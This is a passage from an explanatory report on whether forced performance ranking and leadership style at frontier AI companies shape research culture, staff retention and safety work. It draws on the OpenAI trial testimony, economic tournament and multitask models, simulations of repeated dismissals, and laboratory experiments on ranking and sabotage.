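# Do leadership style and performance ranking at AI companies affect their research culture and safety?

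## The claim and what it would take to show it

In May 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified that ranking researchers and firing some of them does not suit a research laboratory. He said Elon Musk, who co-founded the company and left in 2018, had insisted on both and had done "huge damage" to OpenAI's culture. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman testifies in landmark OpenAI trial* (2026), Altman said that in such a laboratory "people need psychological safety and long periods of time to pursue an idea".

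Altman had an interest in saying so, because Musk was suing him and had since founded a rival company, xAI. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that Musk had sued for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Neither claim depends on how to manage researchers, so the verdict is not evidence for or against what Altman said.

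Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose models. The wider claim behind Altman's statement is that the way leaders run such a company and grade its staff affects its research, determines who stays, and ultimately makes its products safer or more dangerous. Altman did not go that far. His measure was "the kind of research we went on to successfully do", not AI safety.

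### Forced ranking and the case for it

Forced ranking, also called stack ranking or forced distribution, is any system in which managers must place employees in order or fill fixed shares of each grade. The best-known version comes from General Electric (GE), the American conglomerate that Jack Welch ran from 1981 to 2001. Every year the heads of GE's businesses sorted their managers into a top 20%, a middle 70% and a bottom 10%. *Neutron Jack* (Ashworth, 2002) reports that in a group of 20, Welch wanted the names, positions and pay of the top four and the bottom two, and that the bottom two generally had to go. Welch called this the "vitality curve". Others called it "rank and yank", according to *For a time, Jack Welch was the most valuable CEO on earth* (Colvin, 2020), and that name now fits any forced ranking in which those at the bottom lose their jobs. Microsoft, Ford and Conoco rushed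 to copy Welch's policies, according to *Microsoft, GE, and the futility of ranking employees* (Olson, 2013).

Welch and three fellow executives argued in the letter to shareholders in General Electric's *2000 Annual Report* (2001) that a company "must remove that lower 10%, and keep removing it every year". They wrote that people move between the top and the middle all the time, but the bottom tenth tend to stay where they are. They called keeping those people "false kindness", because a later boss would dismiss them in mid-career, when starting again is harder.

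Welch also thought that ranking made people honest. Vollmer (2005) reported that he complained at Stanford in 2005 that in bureaucracies "people are afraid to speak out", and asked why grades should be acceptable all the way to business school but not afterwards. David Calhoun, who spent 27 years at GE before running the ratings company Nielsen, made a similar case in *A CEO's passionate defense of 'stack ranking' employees* (Colvin, 2013). He said that hardly any manager wants to tell an employee that he is falling behind, and that a ranking forces the conversation. Asked whether another way of forcing it would work as well, he said that would be great but he had not found one.

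Welch and Altman both want frankness from their staff, but they disagree about whether ranking encourages or suppresses it. In the same 2001 letter, GE's executives promised that a "miss" on an ambitious goal would not damage anyone's career. They evidently thought this promise was compatible with an annual dismissal quota, but a researcher whose two-year project has just failed might disagree.

Welch later disowned the harsher reading. "Rank and yank implies firing", he said in a 2013 interview, and he had meant only that managers should tell people what to fix and give them time to fix it (Roland Berger, *GE’s legendary CEO Jack Welch on people management*, 2020). He also wrote that year that nobody at the bottom was "summarily shown the door" (Drucker Institute, *Why “Rank-and-Yank” Rankles Jack Welch*). This is hard to reconcile with the letter, which is better evidence because Welch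 signed it while he was still running the company.

The stronger part of the managers' case is that without ranking, many supervisors grade generously. In 2023, 96% of the US government's senior executives received top ratings and fewer than 1% fell below "fully successful", according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal HR Office Moves to Curb High Scores for Senior Staff* (2025). FedManager's *OPM Says New Performance Rating Rules Apply to Current Evaluation Cycle* reports that 43% of employees below that level got the highest grade in 2024. A grade that almost everyone receives can't be used to decide who deserves a bonus or who needs help. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human-resources agency, concluded in *Not Managing Performance* that the habit is probably too ingrained to change without formal limits.

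Managers also say that strong staff want weak colleagues gone. In *Is Big Tech becoming more cutthroat?*, Orosz (2025) recalled talking to managers at Google and Microsoft who struggled to remove engineers who had visibly stopped trying. This shows that managers were frustrated, but it doesn't show whether the best researchers at an AI company feel the same, or would leave if the weakest stayed.

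There is also some reason to doubt GE's premise that the bottom tenth stay at the bottom. Low (2016), in *Performance Of Workers Varies Over Age and Time*, reposted part of a Wall Street Journal report on a study in which employees had only a 33% chance of getting the same rating two years running. The figure covers every grade, not just the lowest, so it does not refute GE outright, but it suggests that a company that fires people on one year's rating will lose some who would have done well the next. Welch conceded this but thought the policy was worth it. The quota also became harder to fill once the obvious poor performers had left. Ashworth found that by the third year some GE managers were nominating people who already planned to retire, and one nominated a man who had died two months before his review.

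### Pay, dismissal and the one-off cull

The effect of a ranking depends heavily on how a company uses it. US federal agencies now use rankings to set pay. *Issuance of Regulations on Performance Appraisal* (Kupor, 2026) announced that the government's ban on forced distribution would end on 6 August 2026, and in September the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) limited high ratings to 40% of employees. *OPM sets 40% cap on high performance ratings for federal employees* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that OPM called the limit "a ceiling, not a target" and that it should mean bigger bonuses for the smaller group at the top. An employee who misses the top ratings may lose money and some pride, but nobody loses their job because of the cap alone.

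GE ranked employees to decide whom to dismiss. It had to place a tenth of them at the bottom every year, however good they were, and everyone knew it would do so again the next year.

A one-off cull is a single round of performance-based dismissals, with no fixed quota afterwards. In February 2025, Meta began dismissing about 5% of its staff, roughly 3,700 people, as low performers. Orosz reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told employees the company would keep some people who had fallen short if it was optimistic about them, and that it planned to refill the posts.

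Real companies blend these. From 2011, Microsoft openly tied pay to five grades, which Orosz says went to 20%, 20%, 40%, 13% and 7% of staff, and it also pushed out people near the bottom. It dropped the system in 2013. But Orosz points out that larger technology companies still sort their staff to find the best and worst performers, so employers do not divide neatly into those that rank and those that do not.

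Altman's testimony combines two practices. He said Musk told two senior colleagues to rank the researchers by accomplishment and "take a chainsaw through a bunch" (quoted in Roth, 2026, *Sam Altman says Elon Musk’s mind games were damaging OpenAI*), which sounds like a single round of firings. But Altman objected to an ongoing practice, in which people at a laboratory must "constantly" show results or lose their jobs. Research on annual ranking is relevant to that objection, but much less so to a single round of firings.

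### Leadership, culture and dissent

The wider claim needs some more terms, illustrated here with an ordinary product launch. Suppose an AI company plans to release a model on a Tuesday. On the Friday before, an engineer finds that the model sometimes helps users break into other people's computers.

Leadership style is how those at the top set goals, treat bad news, share power and reward or punish staff. For example, one chief executive might thank an engineer who brings bad news before a launch, while another might ask why she was running tests so close to it. Leadership style came up at the OpenAI trial, where witnesses spoke of Musk's hot temper and questioned Altman's honesty, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026).

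Research culture is the set of shared habits that determine which ideas people pursue, how long they pursue them, and how far they help and criticise one another. It shows when a colleague from another team gives up her Saturday to repeat the engineer's test, or when a manager is willing to keep funding a training method that has produced nothing for a year.

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can ask questions, object or admit mistakes without being punished. An engineer relies on it when she has to report that her own test was faulty. Safety culture is the priority an organisation gives to safety in practice when it conflicts with speed or profit. A team whose members speak freely may still agree to skip a safety review. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, described such a conflict under oath. She testified that Altman once wrongly told her the company's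 lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

Internal dissent means employees' objections to a decision, raised inside the company or, when that fails, outside it. An engineer who asks the board to postpone a launch is dissenting. Three employees OpenAI fired in 2026 say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

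A safety decision is a choice that directly affects risk, such as when to launch, whether to fund a safety team, or whether to skip a review. A safety outcome is a result of such decisions: an incident, a harm, or a flaw that someone catches before release. Retention is the share of employees still at a company after a given time.

### From practice to outcome

For ranking to make AI safer or more dangerous by way of a company's culture, several things have to happen one after another.

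For performance ranking to affect research culture, it must change how colleagues treat one another. If the number of top grades is limited, helping a colleague may hurt the helper's own chances. *Show me the data*, the Partnership for Public Service's critique of the federal plan, says this gives employees a reason to hoard information, avoid risk and undermine their peers. It adds that the literature OPM cites is wary of forced distribution in organisations that depend on long collaboration. Research laboratories fit that description. Heckman (2026), in *‘A rushed and complicated system,’* reported that by October 2026 the new federal limits had managers playing a numbers game and risked setting teammates against each other. These are warnings and early impressions, and neither source measures how often anyone withheld help.

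The change in behaviour must then affect who stays and who speaks up. A researcher whom nobody helps may leave, or may stay and keep quiet. But Calhoun claimed that people in the bottom third usually leave once they learn where they stand. If he is right, a fall in retention could mean that ranking is working as its defenders intend. Silence also has causes other than ranking. The three former OpenAI employees, whose dispute with the company is over an alleged breach of trust, argue that their dismissal will make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

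Next, the people who stay and speak up must influence a safety decision. Executives can listen politely to an engineer's concerns and launch anyway. A company with frightened staff may still delay a launch because a large customer insists on it.

The decision must also change the outcome. Skipping a review does no harm if the model has no serious flaw, and even a careful review can miss one. Because there are so few frontier companies, even a large difference in how they make decisions might not show up in incident counts.

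Evidence for one of these steps is not evidence for the next. A correlation runs from −1 (two things move in perfect opposition) through 0 (they have no straight-line relation) to 1 (they move in step). Suppose that across many companies ranking had a correlation of 0.5 with guarded behaviour among colleagues, and guarded behaviour had a correlation of 0.5 with skipped safety reviews. If the two known correlations are *a* and *b*, the correlation between ranking and skipped reviews can lie anywhere within *ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)), which here is 0.25 ± 0.75, or from −0.5 to 1. Companies that rank might therefore skip fewer reviews than the rest, perhaps because ranking also helps them remove careless managers.

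Research and safety can also move in opposite directions. If a laboratory ranks people by papers and product launches, output may rise while the staff who check other people's models rank lowest, because it is hard to credit anyone for a flaw that never reached the public. Annual dismissals could instead remove careless engineers along with everyone whose idea takes three years to develop, leaving a company that is safer but discovers less. A laboratory with a patient and contented culture might also build dangerous systems sooner.

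Confounders add to the difficulty. These are third factors that affect both the supposed cause and the supposed effect, and so can make them look linked. Altman testified that morale rose when Musk resigned (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). But Musk had also been fighting his co-founders for control of the company, and staff may have been glad that the fight was over.

One way around the problem is a natural experiment, a change made for reasons other than research that lets researchers compare similar people or organisations with and without a practice. The federal reform could have come close to this. The Partnership for Public Service urged OPM to run pilot projects first, which the agency had not done since 2009. OPM instead issued general rules, which left no obvious group of similar offices for comparison.

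None of the available evidence traces the effect of a ranking rule at an AI company through to a safety outcome. Economists have modeled how self-interested people would behave when ranked, and experimenters have observed volunteers competing in the laboratory. Field studies cover real employees, but at other kinds of employer. The evidence from AI companies themselves includes sworn testimony, company histories and cases of dissent, in which many causes were at work at once. Surveys and safety ratings compare these companies on what staff report and what the companies disclose.

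## What theory predicts about ranking, research and safety work

The economic theory of ranking starts with Lazear and Rosen's *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981), which showed that an employer can get the same work from people by paying them by rank as by paying them for what each produces. Problems arise when the workers in the model can do anything besides work harder.

### Tournaments and sabotage

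In Lazear and Rosen's model, two equally able workers compete for two prizes that the employer fixes in advance. Each worker's output is the sum of effort and luck, which the employer can't tell apart. Whoever produces more gets the larger prize, however narrow the margin. Each worker increases his effort until the burden of a little more equals the expected gain, which is the gap between the prizes multiplied by the rise in his chance of winning. If the employer sets that gap correctly, workers who care only about their average earnings will work as hard as they would for a fair piece rate.

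The two workers are equally able and choose the same effort, so luck alone decides who wins. That does little damage when the loser gets a smaller bonus, but if losing means dismissal, the company fires someone who was as good and worked as hard as the colleague it kept.

According to this theory, ranking makes sense when it is easier to see who did better than to measure how much each person did. Lazear and Rosen contrasted salesmen, whose sales are easy to count, with executives, whose effect on profit is very hard to measure. A researcher is probably more like the executive. But Lazear and Rosen also found that a fixed standard can give people the same incentive as a rival, so a company can motivate effort without rivalry if it can tell whether each person met the standard. For a project that nobody has tried before, that may be harder than judging who did better.

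The 1981 model leaves out the possibility that workers win by sabotaging each other. *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989) added it. Economists define sabotage as any effort by one worker that lowers another's output.

In a small version of the model, two equally able researchers, *i* and *j*, compete for a better grade. Each chooses an amount of effort, *e*, and an amount of harm to the rival, *s*. A unit of harm to *j* puts *i* as far ahead as a unit of *i*'s own effort, so *i* wins with probability *G*(*e*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ − *e*ⱼ − *s*ⱼ), where *G* converts a lead into a chance of winning. Effort lowers a researcher's payoff by *e*²/2 and sabotage lowers it by *k*·*s*²/2, so *k* measures how burdensome sabotage is relative to effort. The better grade is worth *D* more than the worse one.

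When the two are level, a small extra lead raises the chance of winning at the rate *g*(0), the slope of *G* at zero. One more unit of either effort or harm is therefore worth *g*(0)·*D*. One more unit of effort costs *e*, and one more unit of harm costs *k*·*s*. Each researcher stops where cost and gain meet, which gives

*e* = *g*(0)·*D* and *s* = *g*(0)·*D*/*k*.

Suppose that a one-unit lead adds ten percentage points to the chance of winning, so that *g*(0) is 0.1, that sabotage is four times as costly as effort, and that a unit of output is worth $4,000 to the company. With money in thousands of dollars, each researcher then does the following:

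| Prize gap | Effort | Sabotage | Output after sabotage | Value of output minus both costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | $3,500 |
| $24,000 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 | $3,600 |
| $40,000 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | $2,000 |

Doubling the gap from $20,000 to $40,000 doubles effort, sabotage and output, so a manager who looked only at output would think the change had worked. But each extra unit of effort is harder on the researchers than the last, and in a competitive job market the company has to compensate them with higher pay. The best gap is $24,000, compared with $40,000 if sabotage were impossible. The example illustrates Lazear's conclusion that where rewards depend on comparison, some narrowing of pay differences is efficient because it reduces uncooperative behaviour.

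The result is very sensitive to *k*. If harming a colleague is as easy as working, *k* is 1, and the two researchers cancel out each other's effort however large the prize. Destroying a colleague's data would put the culprit's career at risk, but leaving the colleague's question unanswered for three days carries almost no risk. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, a survey of this literature, treat sabotage as the opposite of help, and on that view unanswered questions are mild sabotage. They cite a Microsoft engineer's complaint that colleagues "will openly sabotage other people's efforts", usually by subtly holding back information, though this is only one man's account. Drago and Garvey (1998), in *Incentives for Helping on the Job*, provide broader evidence from Australian employees, who reported less helping and more individual effort where promotion incentives were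 strong. Piece rates and profit-sharing seemed to make little difference, which suggests that the rivalry mattered more than the money. Harbring and Irlenbusch (2011), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, also observed more effort and more sabotage in the laboratory when the prize gap was wider.

Whom people sabotage depends on how prizes are distributed. When several people compete for one top grade, Chowdhury and Gürtler explain, the ablest is usually sabotaged most because they are the most likely to win. Able people may therefore avoid the contest. When there is one bad grade and everyone else is safe, people do best to push down a weak colleague who might otherwise overtake them. GE's curve had both top and bottom grades, so it gave people reasons to sabotage both strong and weak colleagues.

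Group size also affects whether a researcher gains by harming colleagues. Harming one colleague puts her ahead of only that person, whereas effort puts her ahead of everyone. Sabotage is therefore hardly worth the trouble in a pool of 500, but it may be in a team of six, where everyone knows who is at risk of a low ranking.

*D* also varies from person to person. For a federal manager under the new cap, it is a bonus. For a researcher facing dismissal, it is her salary and any unvested shares, minus whatever the next employer offers. The model predicts little effect in either direction on a well-known researcher who could start at a competitor next week, because she has little to lose, but a junior colleague whose visa depends on the job has much more at stake.

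### Measured and unmeasured work

A company also has to choose what to rank people by. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied employees who divide their attention between work their employer can measure and work it can't. They discussed paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

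Holmstrom and Milgrom's cleanest result concerns a builder who renovates a house. The owner can check whether he finishes on time but can't measure his attention to detail, and a job done without any is worthless. The builder doesn't mind working a certain number of hours, and he will divide those hours however the owner asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that the best contract then pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality. Any bonus, however small, would make an hour spent on speed worth more to him than an hour spent on detail, so he would spend all his hours on speed.

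In the month before a release, a researcher at an AI company can try to raise the model's score on a benchmark, a standard test that outsiders use to compare models, or she can look for a flaw that would delay the release. Benchmark work gives her a measurable result that is credited to her, while a search for flaws usually finds nothing. If she does find one, her colleagues miss their launch date.

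Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula sets an employee's best bonus for an hour of benchmark work at the value of that hour minus the value of the flaw-hunting it displaces. This assumes that the employer can measure benchmark work perfectly and can't measure flaw-hunting at all. Suppose an hour on the benchmark is worth $200 to the company and an hour of flaw-hunting is worth $300. If each extra hour on the benchmark displaces half an hour of flaw-hunting, the best bonus is $200 − $150, or $50 an hour. If it displaces 40 minutes, the best bonus is zero. If it displaces more than that, the company would do better to discourage benchmark work. The case for a bonus is weaker still if the employer measures benchmark work imperfectly.

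The same formula can favour rewards when one kind of work makes another easier. A researcher who runs a model through thousands of test questions will notice odd behaviour, so paying her to run the tests may also get the company more of that noticing. Benchmark work and safety work probably compete in some teams and go together in others, which is an empirical question. They almost certainly compete in the last week before a launch, when hours are short.

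Holmstrom and Milgrom also apply the argument to teamwork. They say it is dangerous to reward people for their individual projects when it is hard to tell who contributed what to joint projects. Research laboratories do a lot of joint work of this kind.

They also suggest splitting the jobs as a remedy. One employee gets the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another gets the rest, with weak ones. For an AI company this would mean a separate safety team on fixed salaries. A forced ranking that covers both teams undoes the remedy, because it makes them compete for the same grades.

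The builder is an extreme case because he cares only about money and his own comfort. A researcher who took the job because she worries about dangerous models will keep looking for flaws without a bonus. But if the company ranks staff by measured output, this work lowers her grade, and if it also dismisses its lowest-ranked staff, she is more likely to lose her job than an indifferent colleague. Over several rounds, the company would lose the people who do unmeasured work willingly, even if nobody changed their behaviour.

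Rivalry could also help safety. Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that exposing a politician's lies counts as sabotage in the technical sense but benefits voters. Similarly, a researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in a rival's model lowers the rival's standing and may prevent harm. Ranked colleagues might therefore check each other's work harder than friends would. But they would also have a reason to exaggerate small faults and a strong reason to keep quiet about their own.

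### Failure and the review period

The closest model to Altman's complaint about time is in Gustavo Manso's *Motivating Innovation* (2011). In most theories of pay, the employer's problem is to stop people slacking. Manso added a second problem, which is that employees who work hard may still stick to what they know.

In the model, an employee works for two periods. In each period he can shirk, use a familiar method with a known chance of success, or try a new method with an unknown chance. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but if it succeeds, he learns it is better than the old one and can use it again in the second period.

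Suppose the familiar method has a 50% chance of success each year. Half of new ideas never work, and the other half work four times in five, so an untested idea has a 40% chance of success in its first year. A researcher who uses the familiar method for two years can expect 1.00 successes. One who tries a new idea first can expect 0.40 successes in the first year. In the second year, she keeps the idea if it worked and otherwise returns to the familiar method, so she can expect 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62 successes. Her total is 1.02, so the company should want her to try the new idea.

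Now suppose the company dismisses anyone who fails in the first year. The old method gives the researcher 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75 successes on average, and the new idea gives her 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.72. If she cares about her own record, she will now choose the old method, and the company will lose the experiment even if it never dismisses her.

Changing the timing of rewards has the opposite effect. A bonus for first-year success favours the old method, which has a 50% chance of succeeding that year against 40% for the new idea, but a bonus for second-year success favours the new idea, by 62% to 50%. Manso therefore concludes that employers who want innovation should tolerate early failure, or even reward it, and save the large reward for later success. Under his best contract, an employee who starts badly and ends well earns more than one who starts well and ends badly. An annual ranking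 that ignores earlier years treats the two alike, except that the employee who starts badly may be dismissed before the second year.

All this supports Altman less firmly than it seems to. In Manso's model, the threat of dismissal pushes people towards familiar methods but also stops them from shirking, so Manso found that the best policy for innovation may be to dismiss people either more or less readily than would otherwise make sense. The numbers above also change easily with the assumptions. If the same researcher works for three years and loses her job after any failure in the first two, the new idea comes out ahead again, by 0.98 successes to 0.88, because someone who has found a good idea fails less often afterwards. The threat of dismissal discourages new ideas when the review period is short compared with the time an idea needs to prove itself. In some parts of AI research that time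 is a few weeks, so a yearly review would be more than long enough.

Manso also found timely feedback essential for innovation. Ranking provides one kind of timely feedback, which its defenders cite in its favor. A researcher learns that she came eighth out of ten, but not whether her idea is worth another year of work. Studies have since tested Manso's main prediction by comparing patient and impatient science funders.

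His model does not include safety, but it implies that short review cycles would discourage exploratory safety research, such as a search for new ways to detect deception in an AI model. They would equally discourage exploratory work to make AI models more powerful.

### Quotas in small teams

A quota can also go wrong even if nobody changes their behavior in response to it, because small groups differ from one another.

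Suppose one employee in ten is too weak for the job, weak employees are scattered at random over teams of ten, and managers can identify them without error. To remove them, the company tells every manager to dismiss one person. This is the right number for the 39% of teams that have exactly one weak member (10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹). Another 35% have none (0.9¹⁰), so they lose an adequate employee. The remaining 26% have two or more, so they keep at least one weak employee. The quota is therefore wrong for about 61% of teams.

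Even with flawless judgement, managers in a company with 100 such teams and 1,000 employees would dismiss about 65 of the 100 weak employees and 35 adequate ones. The other 35 weak employees would keep their jobs because they had a weaker teammate. A writer in strategy+business, who had been an expert witness in a 1975 lawsuit over Sandia's ranking system, argued that quotas fail partly because human judgement is limited and partly because companies base them on a bell curve.

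Careful hiring makes the problem worse. If only 5% of staff are weak, 60% of teams have no weak member, and every dismissal from those teams is a mistake. Frontier AI companies can choose from many applicants, so 5% is probably closer to their situation than the 10% that GE assumed. A strong researcher who understands this will also hesitate to join a team of other strong researchers, since one of them must be dismissed.

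Ranking people in larger groups makes mistaken dismissals much less common. If a company ranks people in units of 100 and dismisses ten from each, about 12% of those dismissed are adequate employees, compared with 35% in teams of ten. But someone then has to compare people who do different work under different managers, and a manager who rates generously can protect a whole team. The small-team problem is a reason to avoid rigid quotas at team level, though a company without them could still dismiss its weakest staff every year.

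### What repeated culling does to talent

In 2005, Steven Scullen, Paul Bergey and Lynda Aiman-Smith used a computer simulation to test whether dismissing the lowest-rated employees improves a workforce. They modeled companies that dismissed a fixed share of these employees every year for 30 years and replaced them with promising applicants. They varied the share dismissed, the reliability of the ratings, the quality of hiring and the number of people who left by choice. According to Newswise, the average potential of the workforce rose in every scenario. It grew by about 16% a year in the first two years, 2% in the sixth and 1% in the tenth, and stopped growing after the twentieth.

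*Effects of Forced Distribution Rating Systems on Workforce Productivity and Potential* (Mead and Sibbing, 2012) repeated the exercise with an imaginary company of 1,110 people in groups of ten. Each employee had a fixed potential and a yearly rating that combined it with random error. In the less reliable version, error accounted for half of the variation in ratings. When the company dismissed 10% of employees every year and filled every vacancy with an outsider, average potential rose by 37% in the first year, 17% in the second, 10% in the third and 1% in the tenth.

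The decline occurs because the first round removes people far below the average applicant, so nearly any replacement is an improvement. After a few years those people are gone, and the employees at the bottom are closer in performance to the rest. Bad luck in the ratings then explains more of their position, and a new hire may be no better than the person they replace.

The percentages make the gains sound larger than they are. Mead and Sibbing measured potential on a scale where the average applicant scores zero and one unit is a standard deviation, the usual measure of how far people differ. The 37% rise was a move from 0.38 to 0.53 on that scale, and after ten years the company had reached 0.86. A company that dismissed half as many people, 5% a year, reached 0.76 and so made more than three quarters of the gain. Mead and Sibbing did not simulate a company without firings, but they assumed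 that the weakest employees were more than three times as likely as others to leave by choice, so some of the improvement would surely have happened without a quota.

In both simulations, culling raised average talent even when ratings were poor, which supports Welch on that point. The results favour a short campaign much more than a permanent quota. But neither simulation included the behaviour in the earlier models, where employees withhold help, neglect unmeasured work or abandon risky ideas. Scullen said that the research could not show whether the gain was worth the harm to morale, recruiting or retention. *A new hope for rank and yank* (Mulligan and Bull Schaefer, 2011) found in another simulation that companies could still get some of the improvement if they put people on probation before dismissing them.

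### Replies in favour of ranking

Defenders of ranking have good answers to some of this, including that the models above mostly hold the staff constant, while in reality a ranking changes who applies and who stays. Blume, Baldwin and Rubin (2009), in *Reactions to different types of forced distribution performance evaluation systems*, found that people with higher cognitive ability preferred systems with large differences in reward. If the same is true of AI researchers, a company that pays its best people far more than the rest should attract better researchers.

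That supports steep pay differences, though not necessarily dismissal, and Blume and colleagues found that how low performers were treated mattered most to people. Tournament theory also weakens the sorting argument. Lazear and Rosen showed that weaker workers will try to enter the contests meant for strong ones, because the prizes are better. Ranking alone will not keep them out, so a company also has to hire carefully.

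A better reply is that a ranking can also reward work that is hard to count. A good manager knows who answers questions and who finds flaws, and can grade accordingly. The two-person model supports this. Suppose that for every unit of harm a researcher does to a colleague, the manager takes *m* units off the researcher's own score. The researcher then gains less from sabotage, so the amount of sabotage falls to *g*(0)·*D*·(1 − *m*)/*k*, while effort stays the same. Sabotage disappears when *m* is 1, and if *m* is greater than 1 the amount is negative, which means that the rivals help each other and that a larger prize gap makes them help more.

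So theory predicts that ranking damages cooperation only if managers don't see the cooperation or don't count it. It is unclear how much they see, because much of what they know about helpfulness comes from colleagues, who are rivals under a ranking. In one experiment that Chowdhury and Gürtler describe, subjects underrated the people they were competing with. Safety work is even harder to credit, because a manager can reward someone for finding a flaw but can hardly tell a thorough search that found nothing from a lazy one.

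Doing without ranking also has a drawback. Lazear, whose model is the source of the sabotage argument, warned that better workers may feel disenchanted when everyone's pay is much the same. Mead and Sibbing cite a 2002 survey by the consultancy Hay Group in which 32% of employees agreed that their company tolerated poor performance. A strong researcher who spends her evenings fixing a weak colleague's code may leave too. Able people therefore have a reason to quit under ranking, when they expect sabotage, and a reason to quit without it, and theory doesn't establish which is stronger.

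### The predicted signs

The theoretical models most consistently predict that ranking will raise measured output, at least for a while and for familiar kinds of work. They mostly predict less cooperation, unless managers can see and reward it. Whether ranking should help or hurt safety work depends on what the company measures and on whose AI model has the flaw.

| Model | Measured output | Cooperation | Safety work |
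|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament with sabotage | Up, unless sabotage is very cheap | Down; up if managers reward help enough | Less help with a rival's checks, more fault-finding in a rival's model |
| Multitask | Up | Down where nobody can measure it | Down if it competes with measured work, up if the two go together |
| Manso, with dismissal after early failure | Up for familiar methods, uncertain for new ones | No prediction | Exploratory safety research probably down |
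| Simulated culling | Average talent up at first, then level | Not modeled | Not modeled |

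## Laboratory experiments on forced ranking

In a laboratory, researchers can randomly assign people to work with or without a forced ranking. Any other differences between the two groups are then due to chance, so confounders are much less of a concern than when comparing companies. But the workers are mostly students, and the job lasts an afternoon. Nearly all of these experiments also rank people for a bonus, and people lost their place because of a low rank in only one.

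### Routine work done alone

In *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution*, Berger, Harbring and Sliwka (2013) found that forced grades raised output by about 6% to 12%. In their main experiment, 256 people worked in groups of one supervisor and three workers. The workers counted the sevens in blocks of random digits, in rounds of two and a half minutes. They earned two points for a right answer and lost half a point for a wrong one. After each round, the supervisor saw everyone's score and graded each worker from 1 to 5. A worker graded 1 received a €10 bonus, and a worker graded 5 received none. The supervisor earned 30 cents for every point the workers scored and did not pay for the bonuses.

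Half of the supervisors could at first grade as they liked. The others had to give one worker a 1 or a 2, another a 3, and the last a 4 or a 5. Berger's doctoral thesis, *Compensation, Performance and Selection* (2011), reports that the supervisors who could grade freely gave one of the top two grades 82% of the time. Even the weakest worker in the group got one in about 60% of cases. Students had little reason to count faster when they could earn €10 even if they came last.

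Over the first eight rounds, groups with forced grades scored about 67 points a round, compared with about 64 for groups without them. Among groups that kept the same rule for eight more rounds, the gap grew to about 9%. In a separate version of the experiment, where supervisors paid half of every bonus themselves, the gap was about 12%, although it became unreliable in the later rounds. Workers under forced grades made hardly any more mistakes than the others.

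Some supervisors graded honestly without a quota. Berger found that when they spread their grades by one step, their groups produced about 6% more in the next round than groups where everyone got the same grade. This is weaker evidence than the random comparison because these supervisors chose how to grade, but it suggests that workers responded to grades that reflected their work, whether or not a quota forced the supervisor to give them. It also supports David Calhoun's point that most managers won't give such grades unless forced to.

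The forced grades also saved money. In Berger's figures, the average grade worsened from 1.70 to 2.78, so the average bonus fell from about €8.25 to €5.55. The students did more work for a third less in bonuses, but they had no other employer to move to.

Loberg, Nüesch and Foege (2021), in *Forced distribution rating systems and team collaboration*, found a similar gain with no reduction in total pay. In each group, three students each sorted a pile of playing cards into sequences while a supervisor watched. The supervisor then divided €45 among them. Supervisors who could choose the split usually kept within €5 of equal shares, while the others had to give one student €30, another €15 and the third nothing. The forced split cut the average time from 314 seconds to 274 (about 13%) without increasing errors.

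In a 2026 paper in the Journal of Economic Psychology, Eric Cardella, Tamar Kugler and Kyle Mao tested how the threat of dismissal affects performance. They gave 194 university students five minutes to type as many ISBNs (book identification numbers) as they could. *The hidden cost of firing your lowest performers* (Miller, 2026) reports that students who knew the bottom half would have to leave the study typed about 21.5% more entries than a baseline group, with no loss of accuracy. Both groups were competing for the same bonus, so the difference measures what the threat of dismissal added to ordinary competition.

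Competition doesn't always raise output, even in simple work. *Rethinking worker motivation* (Asri and Asri, 2026) describes a large online experiment in which bonuses for the top performers reduced productivity, and concludes that tournaments discourage endurance. One possible reason is that some people see no chance of winning. Huesmann, Ndiaye and colleagues (2024) ranked 352 practising and future physicians in small teams, and found that adding a new rank increased effort only among those able to reach it. Berger had grouped workers of similar ability so that everyone had a realistic chance of the top grade. The gain would probably be smaller in a team with one strong worker and two beginners.

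The effect of forced grading also depended on what people were used to. Some of Berger's groups worked for eight rounds with free grading before switching to forced grading. They scored about five points more than the comparison groups in the first round after the change and were still ahead in the second, but scored two to three points less in each of the last six rounds. Berger attributes this decline to people getting used to good grades and becoming discouraged when they could no longer earn them.

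Groups that made the opposite change, from forced to free grading, did better. They produced about 7% more than groups that had never had forced grades, although this difference may be due to chance. Their supervisors kept distinguishing between good and bad work after the rule ended. A company might therefore get some of the benefit of forced grading from a temporary quota that teaches managers to grade honestly. The simulations of repeated culling similarly favoured a short campaign.

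### Work that depends on colleagues

Berger and colleagues then gave workers in 32 other groups a button that froze a colleague's screen for 20 seconds. Pressing it also froze the worker's own screen for three seconds, and the victim never learned who had done it. Under forced grades, workers pressed it about eight times per group each round, twice as often as under free grading. Eight presses used up about three of the group's seven and a half minutes of combined working time. With the button available, groups scored about 33 points a round under forced grades and 51 under free grading.

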